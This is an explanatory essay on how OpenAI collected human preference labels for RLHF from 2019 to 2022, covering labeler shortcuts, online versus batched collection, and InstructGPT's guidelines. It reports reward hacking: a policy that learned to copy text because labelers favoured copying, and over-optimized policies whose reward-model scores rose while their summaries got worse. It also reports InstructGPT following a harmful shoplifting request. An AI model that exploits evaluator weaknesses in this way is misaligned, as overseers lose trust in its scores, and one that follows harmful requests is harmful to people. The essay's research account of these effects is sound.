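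The policy had mostly learned to copy. On Reddit, 71% of the sentences in its summaries came straight from the post, and on news, 98% came straight from the article. It copied selectively, starting its summary with the first three words of a Reddit post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "hello". Labelers still slightly preferred a trivial method that copied the first three sentences of every text, choosing it over the trained policy on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

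One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each of several models:

| Model | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on 60,000 human labels | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate human summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on human summaries, then on 60,000 labels | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

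The models that wrote in their own words often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied from the source text, and those summaries were accurate. Labelers therefore chose them, and training made copying more common. The guidelines told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but never mentioned copying.

Labelers also preferred copied sentences to human summaries that the researchers considered accurate, so accuracy doesn't fully explain their preference for copying. According to OpenAI, labelers wanted to work as quickly as possible, and the rule "if the summary copies, then select it" let them do so. Scale had caught a similar shortcut, picking the longest continuation, but nobody caught this one in time.

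Ziegler and colleagues blame online collection, which made quality control harder, but that is probably only part of the reason. Scale's main check compared labelers with more trusted ones. If the trusted labelers also favored copying, the check would have rewarded that preference. The final evaluation had the same weakness because it used Scale's labelers and the same instructions as training. Ziegler and colleagues call such evaluation "perilous" because a policy can do well by exploiting the labelers' quirks.

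On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38% of the time, according to the appendix. A rule that labelers shared and researchers didn't could explain this gap, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure. The researchers calculated these figures after collecting the data, too late to change the guidelines for those runs.

### Three problems and a reversed sign

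The researchers concluded that online collection had been necessary for their best summaries, but they had three complaints about it.

Collecting labels, training the reward model and training the policy all happened together in one distributed system. This complexity slowed development, and a bug in any part broke the whole run.

The researchers also had trouble debugging the machine learning, because they couldn't easily work on one part at a time. They often had to switch to offline training, for example to train a reward model separately, and then switch back. Rahtz had similar trouble when rebuilding the 2017 system.

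Quality control was the third problem. Scale worked hard to adapt its checks to the short deadlines, but quality was still difficult to maintain over long periods. The researchers often learned of a decline only after a run had finished, sometimes well after.

In one well-known bug, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the outputs that people would rate lowest. A reversed reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The guidelines had labelers rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had ended.

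Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving labelers something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line. Labelers were in the training loop throughout the project but could only answer the questions they received.

### The argument for batches

Ziegler and colleagues planned to use batched collection in future work. If the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, labelers don't have to answer within minutes, and the vendor can go back to checking a batch before delivering it. The vendor could also choose new benchmark tasks from each batch's outputs, so that the benchmarks would resemble ordinary tasks again. Engineers can repair the reward model and the policy separately.

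Retraining the reward model from scratch for each batch takes little compute, because human labels are expensive and so there are never very many of them. Batches also make it easier to choose what to label. Researchers already had methods for picking the most informative examples from a large unlabeled pool, and these work for reward models too.

Ziegler and colleagues compared only the two extremes, as the Pong test had in 2017, and didn't test batched collection themselves. But they cited a 2016 study of dialogue systems by Jiwei Li and colleagues, which found in simulation that online and batched training performed similarly.

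The code OpenAI released covered only the offline case. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) used it to reproduce the learning curves for the style tasks almost exactly, although part of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted. The reproduction needed no labelers because the old labels were still available.

Faults can be hard to find even when the work is separated into stages. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes one user's attempt to adapt the released code to music, with about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds of training and sampling. The code automatically gave a score of −1 to any output without a period in the right place. The rule suited English sentences, but most pieces in the music notation had no periods, so every sample got the same score. Even after the user removed the rule, the trained model won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons.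 The user suspected that there were too few ratings.

A larger comparison suggests that batches give up some of the benefit of fresh labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Google language model with nine billion parameters in several ways. The offline version collected all its choices on answers from the starting model. The batched version retrained after every 25,600 choices, and the online version updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64. Batched and online training both did much better than offline training. They add that shorter rounds improve results further, but that retraining so often takes too much computation. Their best online method also picked the pairs of answers that the reward model was most uncertain about. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched offline training with 200,000.

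These choices came from a simulated labeler, a larger reward model that Google had trained on real human feedback. It answers immediately and takes no shortcuts, so the experiment measures the value of fresh labels without the problems that OpenAI and Scale had with human labelers. If each update had to wait 30 minutes for people to provide its 64 answers, the waiting alone would take about six and a half days in a run with 20,000 choices. Earlier online methods also tended to collapse partway through training, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive number to each training signal.

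Batches became normal in commercial practice. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers preference labels every week for six weeks, and the customer may have to reserve math or coding labelers weeks in advance. OpenAI switched to large batches soon after the GPT-2 project, when Stiennon and colleagues collected labels for Reddit summaries in 2020.

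## Reddit summaries in 2020 and the move to large batches

OpenAI used Reddit posts again in its next project but stopped collecting labels while its models were training. Stiennon and colleagues, including Ziegler and Christiano, trained models to summarize a post in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Because the 2019 labelers had favored copied sentences over summaries that the researchers thought were better, the team now sent labelers large batches of comparisons, retrained its models between batches, and trained and supervised the labelers itself.

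Labelers preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the rate was 43%. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters reached 70%, according to OpenAI. Correcting for length lowers that last rate to 65%, because labelers liked longer summaries and the policies learned to write as much as the limit allowed.

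### Writing the guidelines

The researchers started by making many comparisons themselves. They hired a few labelers to make comparisons too, discussed their disagreements, and then drafted guidelines for a larger group.

The 2020 guidelines listed six qualities for labelers to consider, roughly in order of importance: whether the summary captures the essence of the post, then clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. There was no fixed rule for weighing one quality against another, and labelers were supposed to learn how to do this through practice and feedback. They also got a table of Reddit slang and a worked example. The 2019 guidelines for Reddit summaries were four short bullet points.

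Labelers following the same longer guidelines could still disagree. In one post, a woman worries that shopping for a wedding dress will make her cry about not having a mother, and that this will offend her future mother-in-law. One summary captured more of her situation but wrongly claimed that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but left out most of the story. Four labelers chose the first and three the second. The researchers picked this example because it was hard.

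### Hiring, training and dismissing labelers

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge. During paid training, new labelers all labeled the same set of comparisons. After some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers' choices.

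Labelers earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed. In 2019, some had found that they could earn much more by picking the longest text without reading it. Hourly pay removes that reward for rushing, but it also means the company pays for slow work, which is probably why the standard covered speed.

After training, labelers worked through large batches. About 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool that other labelers also answered. The researchers used these answers as a rough measure of quality and showed labelers the cases where they had disagreed with others. Unlike benchmark tasks, shared questions don't need a trusted answer in advance, so a team can take them from the same outputs as the rest of the batch. That avoids a problem from 2019, when the benchmark tasks came to look different from the ordinary ones.

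The researchers also occasionally did comparisons themselves to measure how much each labeler agreed with them. They answered questions in a shared chat room, where labelers could also discuss difficult comparisons with each other. They held office hours and had occasional one-on-one video calls about disagreements. Good labelers stayed for the whole project, and the researchers dismissed the weakest.

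Stiennon and colleagues made this procedure stricter as the project went on, so the earliest labels probably had less supervision than the last ones.

### The website and the time per label

OpenAI had hired its own labelers and couldn't rely on a crowdsourcing site's software, so it built a website for them. Each labeler had a profile, which let the researchers give different comparisons to different people. Labelers could explain their choices or raise concerns about a question. The answers could go straight into a central database that held all the team's human data.

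For each comparison on the website, the labeler first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This "naive interpretation" could reveal ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The labeler then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary the labeler preferred, but used the confidence ratings to study label quality.

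Stiennon and colleagues report that labeling the training set took thousands of hours. If that means at least 2,000 hours, the roughly 65,000 labels took an average of at least 110 seconds each, compared with three to five seconds for a pair of Atari clips. The live system of 2019 had needed about 5,000 labels an hour. At 110 seconds per label, that would have taken more than 150 people working at the same time, about twice as many as OpenAI hired for the entire project. Labeling this carefully was therefore only practical if the policy could be trained without waiting for new labels.

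### How often people agreed

The researchers measured agreement in several ways, always leaving out cases where someone had no preference:

| Who was compared | Which summaries | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| A labeler and a researcher | One 1.3-billion-parameter starting model | 77% ± 2% |
| Two researchers | The same model | 73% ± 4% |
| A labeler and a researcher | Estimate for all the reward model's training data | 73% ± 3% |
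| Two labelers | The reward model's training data | 72% |

In 2020, labelers seem to have agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other, but the four-point difference is within the margin of error. The change from 2019 is more informative, because labelers then agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other on the Reddit summaries of Ziegler and colleagues. That gap had clearly disappeared by 2020.

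Agreement also depended on the summaries being compared. It ranged from about 65% for the least skilled labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained policy, presumably because they were often similar in quality. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so some of the disagreement came from misreadings and oversights that people could fix by talking.

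Agreement among labelers can look high even when the whole group shares a bad habit, as in 2019. In 2020, the researchers checked the labelers' reasoning after a surprising result: labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The researchers went through 143 of these judgments and found 20 in which the labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of the 20, the human summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers' choices were reasonable. Some of the 2019 labelers' preference for copied news text may have been reasonable too.

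### Why they bought one label per comparison

For some comparisons, the researchers had answers from three labelers. Taking the majority answer raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected only one label per comparison, because they wanted to label as many comparisons as possible.

Voting helps less than it would if labelers' mistakes were independent. If three labelers each matched a researcher 72% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority would match the researcher about 81% of the time. But more votes don't help when labelers share a misunderstanding or when the researcher made the mistake.

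Collecting three labels per comparison also means getting a third as many comparisons for the same money. In tests with 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. At that rate, cutting the data to a third would lower accuracy by a little under 2%. Stiennon and colleagues don't report whether cleaner labels would have made up for that loss, so their choice was plausible but untested.

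Another finding suggests that reward models can tolerate a fair amount of noise. When the researchers left out labels that people had given with low confidence, the reward model became less accurate. Leaving out the labelers with lower agreement rates didn't help either.

This is consistent with dismissing the weakest labelers. Suppose one labeler is right 65% of the time and another 85%. By the standard measure, a label from the first carries about a sixth as much information as one from the second. It makes little sense to pay both the same wage for another hour, but the weaker labeler's existing labels are already paid for and still contain some information.

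The researchers filtered the data more strictly when choosing between reward models. They kept only labels above a confidence threshold, which they set for each labeler so that the remaining labels would match a researcher's about 80% of the time.

### One growing dataset

Each time the researchers trained a reward model, they used all the labels collected so far. They published the number of labels for each pair of sources, such as two summaries from the same model, but not the totals for each reward model. Adding up their entries gives the following:

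| Round | New labels | Total labels | Share collected for earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0% |
| 2 | 31,124 | 41,914 | 26% |
| 3 | 5,231 | 47,145 | 89% |
| 4 | 17,564 | 64,709 | 73% |

The first 10,790 labels helped train the reward models of all four rounds. If each round had needed a new set of labels, the project would have required about 164,600, two and a half times as many as it collected. The third and fourth rounds each produced a small and a large reward model from the same data, so the project trained six reward models in total.

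Old labels stay useful because each one compares two fixed texts. A labeler's first-round preference for one summary over another still holds when a better policy is training. Stiennon and colleagues kept all their old labels, unlike the 2017 Atari team, and added new batches because the old labels alone would have left the reward model exposed to distribution shift.

The sources of the summaries changed from round to round. The first round used only summaries by Reddit posters and by a model trained to imitate them. Later rounds added "best-of-N" summaries. To produce one, a model writes N summaries of a post, the current reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one goes to labelers. This is an easy way to get high-scoring summaries without training a policy. The fourth round relied mostly on trained policies. About 69% of its new labels involved at least one summary from a trained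 policy, and nearly half compared two summaries from the same policy.

The researchers chose this mix without a systematic plan, doing whatever seemed best at the time, and thought a simpler procedure could probably reproduce their results. They also changed their training settings and cleaned the dataset along the way, so the procedure varied across the four rounds.

### Checking for labeler drift

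Combining old and new labels works only if they follow the same standard. That standard may shift as new labelers join and experienced ones slowly change what they look for, which Stiennon and colleagues call "labeler drift". Drift could make a reward model learn from conflicting sets of judgments, or make a policy appear to improve only because labelers' tastes had changed.

To check whether the labelers had changed over time, the researchers had them compare summaries from the starting model with summaries by the original posters in most batches. Neither source is trained on the labels, so a change in how often each one wins would probably mean that the labelers had changed. The researchers found that the share of wins stayed roughly constant, apart from random variation.

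This check takes little effort, but it can miss a lot. The third round's training data has 438 comparisons between the latest small starting model's summaries and the posters' own. That sample size gives a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so a shift of three or four points could easily be mistaken for noise. These comparisons also might not show whether labelers had become stricter about something that matters only for polished summaries.

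The starting model also changed during the project. For each starting model, all the comparisons in the training data between its summaries and the posters' summaries were added in a single round. Unless the researchers kept other comparisons outside the training data, the check could detect drift between batches within a round better than drift from the first round to the last.

### Training too hard against a fixed reward model

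The reward model stayed fixed while a policy trained, so the researchers tested how far they could optimize a policy against it. They trained several policies against a third-round reward model, using a different KL penalty size for each, and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with the ones the posters had written.

With a strong penalty, the policies stayed close to the starting model, and labelers preferred their summaries to the starting model's. As the penalty got weaker, the predicted preference kept rising while labelers' actual preference fell, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

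In one post, a 28-year-old asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The summary from a heavily over-optimized policy began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and later included the phrase "shitty ass policy". Such summaries still gave a rough idea of the post, but they were long, strange and badly written.

The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the starting model. For a 48-token summary, that means each token was typically about 180 times as likely as under the starting model. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy had a divergence of 18, which means each token was typically about 1.5 times as likely.

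The third-round reward model had also never been trained on labels for outputs this unusual, because its labels covered policies with a divergence of at most about 3. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a policy goes far beyond the labeled outputs, the same problem Christiano and colleagues had found in Pong.

OpenAI reported that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written ones, which gave a rough sign of when to stop optimizing against the reward model. But researchers could find this point only by asking labelers to judge the policies, because the reward model's score kept rising past it.

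### Why a fixed reward model worked this time

In 2017, policies trained on a fixed reward model had done badly. Three years later, a fixed reward model produced summaries that labelers preferred to human ones. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this:

| Experiment | KL penalty | The policy started as | Labels covered trained policies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari, 2017, all labels first | No | An untrained model | No | Poor |
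| Atari, 2018, new policy on an old reward model | No | An untrained model | Yes | Much worse than the original method in three of nine games |
| Summaries, 2019, offline collection | Yes | A general language model | No | Worse than online collection |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Yes | A model trained on human summaries | Yes | Preferred to human summaries |

The KL penalty may be part of the explanation, since weakening it in 2020 ruined the summaries, but it can't be all of it. Ziegler and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in 2019, and their offline policies still lost to the online ones on both summary tasks.

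Later research also suggests that the penalty has a limited effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments that used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Changing the size of the penalty didn't change a policy's quality at a given distance from its starting model. The penalty only made the policy stop improving earlier, which had a similar effect on quality to ending training sooner. If the same holds for human judges, the penalty can keep a policy within the range where the reward model works but can't widen that range.

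Pretraining probably widened the range of outputs the reward models could judge. The Atari reward models had to learn what was happening on the screen as well as what people wanted. The 2020 reward models started from language models that had already learned to summarize Reddit posts, so they mainly had to learn from the labels which summaries people prefer. On news summaries, which the larger reward model had never been trained to judge, it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate at which labelers agreed with each other.

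The reward models still had odd weaknesses. The larger reward model scored a post's title above the same title repeated twice only 58% of the time. It was also biased toward long summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. A policy trained for long enough could exploit either weakness, so training still needs a limit even with a pretrained reward model.

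Repeated batches directly addressed the problem that had caused the Pong failure. Before the fourth round, the labels covered policies with a KL divergence of up to about 3. The fourth round added thousands of labels for two policies with divergences of about 9 and 19. The final policies had divergences of 18 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one, each measured from its own starting model. The last reward models stayed fixed while these policies trained, but people had already labeled outputs from policies that had moved about as far.

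If distribution shift had still been a serious problem, the reward model should have been much worse than people at judging the final policy's summaries. It wasn't, as far as the measurements can show:

| Summaries from | Larger reward model and a labeler | Two labelers |
|---|---|---|
| The 6.7-billion-parameter starting model | 69.7% ± 1.1% | 70.8% ± 2.6% |
| The final policy trained from it | 62.3% ± 2.1% | 60.4% ± 5.9% |

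The reward model's agreement with labelers fell by about seven points, but labelers' agreement with each other fell by more. The simplest explanation is that the final policy's summaries were harder to tell apart. However, the margin of error on labelers' agreement is wide enough to hide a modest loss in the reward model's accuracy.

Labels from trained policies aren't enough by themselves either, as Ibarz and colleagues showed with frozen Atari reward models. The new policies they trained against those models had no KL penalty to keep them near familiar behavior.

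The best explanation is therefore that pretraining gave the policy and the reward model a good start, repeated batches extended the labels to better summaries, and the KL penalty kept the policy from moving too far in each run. Nobody removed these features one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. The 2020 result is also consistent with the 2017 one, since the batches supplied labels for the kind of behavior the policy would later produce.

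### How much credit the batches deserve

Stiennon and colleagues introduced batches and close supervision of labelers together, so their results don't show how much of the improvement over 2019 came from batching. They didn't test close supervision with online collection, or batches with the earlier, lighter supervision.

The number of labels can't explain much of the improvement. The final reward models used 64,709 labels, while the largest runs in 2019 used 60,000, each a choice among four outputs.

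Other changes could explain more. The smaller policy had nearly twice as many parameters as the 2019 policy, and the larger had almost nine times as many. The researchers also trained a separate network to predict rewards during reinforcement learning, which worked better than sharing parameters with the policy.

The starting model also affects how much a policy copies. In 2019, a policy trained on human summaries before reinforcement learning copied only 6% of its sentences from Reddit posts, far less than the policy that started directly from GPT-2, even though both used labels from the live system. Starting the 2020 policies from a model trained on human summaries could therefore have prevented most of the copying even without better labels. The 2019 policy that copied less was still often inaccurate, so reducing copying didn't guarantee good summaries.

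Batching and supervision were also hard to separate in practice. Reading summaries twice, discussing disagreements and retraining labelers all take time that a live run doesn't allow, so batches may have improved the labels mostly by making this supervision possible. Labels of the same quality from a live run might have been just as useful.

Testing this would have been expensive. Training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days (one graphics processor running for 320 days), on top of the thousands of hours of labeling. The researchers couldn't even afford to test whether the labelers' time would have been better spent writing good summaries for the model to imitate.

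## InstructGPT in 2022, with screening and guidelines for general tasks

For InstructGPT, OpenAI extended its 2020 procedure from Reddit summaries to almost anything customers asked a language model to do. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3, the company's general language model, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Their labelers compared outputs such as rap lyrics, book recommendations, explanations of code and replies to emails. Because some requests were sexual, violent or political, OpenAI wanted labelers who could handle sensitive material. It also wanted guidelines that would work for tasks nobody had listed in advance.

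In 85% of comparisons, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the largest GPT-3 model, which had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of this GPT-3 model. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second.) The labelers' pay was a further cost, which OpenAI did not publish.

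### Prompts from customers

The researchers first had labelers write demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. They used comparisons and reinforcement learning afterwards. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so labelers had few suitable prompts to answer at first.

Labelers wrote the first prompts themselves. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some followed uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained early InstructGPT models on the demonstrations and offered them in its Playground, a web page for trying out models. OpenAI notified customers that it could train on what they typed. The researchers removed near-duplicates, kept at most 200 prompts per user and filtered personal information out of the training data.

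Customers eventually supplied about 80% of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set. Nearly half of the prompts asked for a piece of text, such as an advertisement or a story, and only 4.2% asked for a summary.

Public datasets were a poor substitute for these prompts. The researchers also trained separate copies of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two large collections of language tasks with instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues think this is partly because public datasets favor tasks that a program can score, such as classification and answering questions, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

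The variety also made labeling harder, because a labeler had to guess what a stranger meant without knowing where the answer would appear. Labelers marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. They could skip a task if it was very unclear or needed expertise they didn't have.

### Four screening tests

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, half as many as in 2020. Scale AI (2022) describes them as a mix of freelancers whom OpenAI hired itself and specialists whom Scale recruited. Candidates first went through a screening process with four criteria:

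| Criterion | What candidates did | How OpenAI judged it | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive speech | Flagged prompts and outputs that could cause strong negative feelings | Agreement with the researchers' flags | 75% |
| Ranking | Ranked several outputs by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
| Demonstrations | Answered sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced reply | Average of the researchers' ratings, from 1 to 7 | 6 |
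| Self-assessment | Named topics or cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | The researchers' judgment | None |

The researchers wanted a team that could recognize offensive content about many different groups, but for legal reasons they couldn't hire people by demographic criteria. Instead, they asked candidates to assess what they felt able to judge, and chose among them using anonymized results. The self-assessment had no score, so the final choice was subjective.

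A 75% cutoff for rankings is high. In 2020, two OpenAI researchers had agreed on only 73% of summary comparisons, so a researcher might have failed this test if the cutoff had been applied strictly. But the screening outputs may have been easier to tell apart, and the cutoff was only a guide.

OpenAI trained and supported the labelers it hired much as it had in 2020. Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey about themselves and the work. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. None of them disagreed that the pay was fair, but less satisfied labelers may not have replied.

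### Guidelines that changed during the project

Ouyang and colleagues revised the guidelines as they found confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. They also changed the questions labelers answered about each output, so some prompts lack answers to some questions.

The researchers initially had labelers judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped this question because labelers had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. For example, a toxic paragraph is harmful in a customer chat but could be useful for training a program that detects toxic language. Labelers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violence, denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

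The largest change was in the labelers' priorities. They put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers said these two were what they really cared about. Training for those priorities would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request. Ouyang and colleagues left that for later, because the right answer depends on the application and a model might learn to refuse innocent requests too.

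The trained models reflected the earlier priorities. When the researchers asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the largest InstructGPT model suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee, while GPT-3 continued the prompt with more questions. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, but they also wrote that the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they followed harmful instructions.

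Putting helpfulness first did not make the models less truthful overall. On tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labelers could still mark an answer down for a false statement, if only because it made the answer less useful.

The guidelines encouraged labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, then listed some possibilities.

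Changing the guidelines is harder after labels have been collected, because each label records which answer the labeler preferred, but not whether they would have preferred it under different priorities. To train a reward model that put truthfulness first, OpenAI would have had to relabel at least the pairs in which the more helpful answer was less truthful.

### A borderline comparison under the published rule

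In the final evaluations, labelers normally ranked the more truthful and harmless output higher. They made an exception if all three of these conditions held:

1. The other output was much more helpful.
2. It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task was not in a high-stakes area, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

One of the published sample prompts is "What are some key points I should know when studying Ancient Greece?" Suppose answer A explains eight well-chosen points but dates the Battle of Marathon to 480 BC instead of 490 BC. Answer B has two accurate sentences, which mention only that Greece had city-states and that Athens was a democracy. (Both answers are invented for this example.)

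The labeler should choose A because all three conditions hold: A is much more helpful, its one wrong date is a small error, and a study guide isn't high-stakes. If any condition failed, the labeler should choose B, which is more truthful.

Small changes to the example reverse the result:

| Case | A much more helpful? | A only slightly less truthful? | Low stakes? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
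| A gets one date wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | A |
| A also invents a Greek conquest of Rome | Yes | No | Yes | B |
| The question is about treating an injury, and A has one small error | Yes | Yes | No | B |

In the injury case, a labeler following the training priorities would probably choose A, because helpfulness came first. The same two answers could therefore get opposite labels in training and in evaluation.

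Labelers still had to decide what counted as "much" or "slightly". The guidelines' test for borderline cases was which output the labeler would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. If two outputs were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, labelers gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm an end user, and marked a tie if they couldn't tell.

### Ranking four to nine outputs

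On the labeling website, people first gave each output a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about problems such as invented facts. They then ranked all the outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings.

Ranking sped up collection because each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs, so the 33,207 training prompts gave between 199,242 and 1,195,452 pairs. Training used fewer pairs because OpenAI encouraged labelers to mark ties and the researchers dropped tied pairs.

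Even the lower figure is about three times the 64,709 labels collected by 2020, but pairs from one ranking contain overlapping information. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so the third pair adds nothing. Nine outputs can be ranked in 362,880 orders. Identifying one order takes about as much information as 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no answers, roughly half the 36 pairs that nine outputs produce.

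This overlap led the reward model to overfit, which means it learned details of the training examples that didn't help it judge new ones. An overfitted model might learn that one particular poem usually wins, for instance, without learning what makes a poem good. The researchers had at first shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, so each output from a ranking of nine appeared in eight pairs scattered through the dataset. The model could adjust to that output eight separate times, and it overfitted after a single pass through the data.

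The solution was to process all pairs from one prompt together. For a prompt with K outputs, the loss became:

loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The sum covers every pair in the ranking, where y_w is the preferred output in each pair. Dividing by the number of pairs gives each prompt equal weight. Without this step, a ranking of nine outputs would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

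The reward model now scored each output once and used that score in all its pairs, so nine outputs needed nine passes through the model instead of 36. The model also predicted new comparisons much better. The researchers used 64 prompts per update and went through the data once, for about 519 updates in total. Going through the data several times still caused overfitting.

### One reward model for policies of every size

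Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of all three sizes. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could potentially predict labelers' choices better, but its training was less stable. That made it less suitable as the starting point for the value function, a network that predicts rewards during reinforcement learning. Using a reward model and value function of that size would also have greatly increased the computation required. In early tests, the 6-billion-parameter reward models produced policies that were just as good.

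Sharing a reward model also made policies of different sizes easier to compare, since all of them trained for the same reward. With a shared model, labelers didn't need to make any more comparisons for three policies than for one, even though the largest policy was 135 times the size of the smallest.

Most comparisons used outputs from models trained on demonstrations, and only some used outputs from policies trained by reinforcement learning. InstructGPT therefore depended less on fresh labels than the last round of the 2020 project, which relied mostly on outputs from reinforcement learning policies.

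The KL penalty probably helped make this possible. In tests at different strengths, labelers gave poor ratings to policies trained with no penalty or with a very strong one (β = 2). The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The penalty mattered here, although Anthropic's researchers had suspected that they could do without it.

### Agreement among labelers and with outsiders

The labelers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI also hired a separate group of held-out labelers, who supplied no training data. They came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test, and they agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

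Oddly, the unscreened, held-out labelers agreed with each other more than the screened ones did. The gap is too large to be sampling error alone, and Ouyang and colleagues don't explain it. The held-out labelers may have had easier comparisons, since in 2020 the agreement rate had varied from about 65% to 85% depending on the comparison and the labeler. The figures don't show that screening made people more consistent with each other, but OpenAI also wanted it to find people who would notice sensitive content.

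OpenAI used a held-out group of labelers mainly to test whether the policies had learned the tastes of a few individuals. The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did.

To test the reward model similarly, the researchers divided the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and evaluated them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers from their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of new labelers 69.6%. This small drop suggests that most of what the models learned was not specific to individual labelers.

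Both tests used people from the same hiring channels, so neither test would reveal a habit that all of those people shared, such as a preference for longer answers. The results show that OpenAI could replace its labelers with similar ones, but provide little evidence about how other users would choose.

### Whose preferences the labels record

Critics can object that about 40 people made choices that would shape a product for far more people. If one labeler ranked the outputs for each prompt, the average labeler handled about 830 prompts. Most comparisons got only one label because of cost, so readers can rarely tell from the dataset where a second labeler would have disagreed.

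Ouyang and colleagues accept much of this objection and describe several groups whose preferences affected the result. Labelers made the choices, but as paid workers following instructions written by researchers, who also answered questions about difficult cases. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and their interests can conflict with those of their users, such as when a company wants people to stay on its website for as long as possible. The customers weren't representative either. For most of the project, OpenAI chose them from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees, which biased the group toward people in those employees' networks.

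The InstructGPT researchers defend the small team of labelers on practical grounds: forty people working full-time can discuss hard cases with them in a way that thousands of occasional workers can't. They claim only to have shown that the method can fit a model to one specific group for one application, not that this was the right group. They think no model can satisfy everyone at once, and suggest training models that adapt to different groups, or giving more weight to members of a minority when a text particularly affects them.

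This defense is reasonable for an experiment but weaker for a product, and OpenAI's customers were already using these models. Giving a minority's judgments more weight would also require multiple labels per comparison and some record of who made them. Most comparisons in OpenAI's dataset lacked multiple labels, and the company couldn't hire by demographic group.

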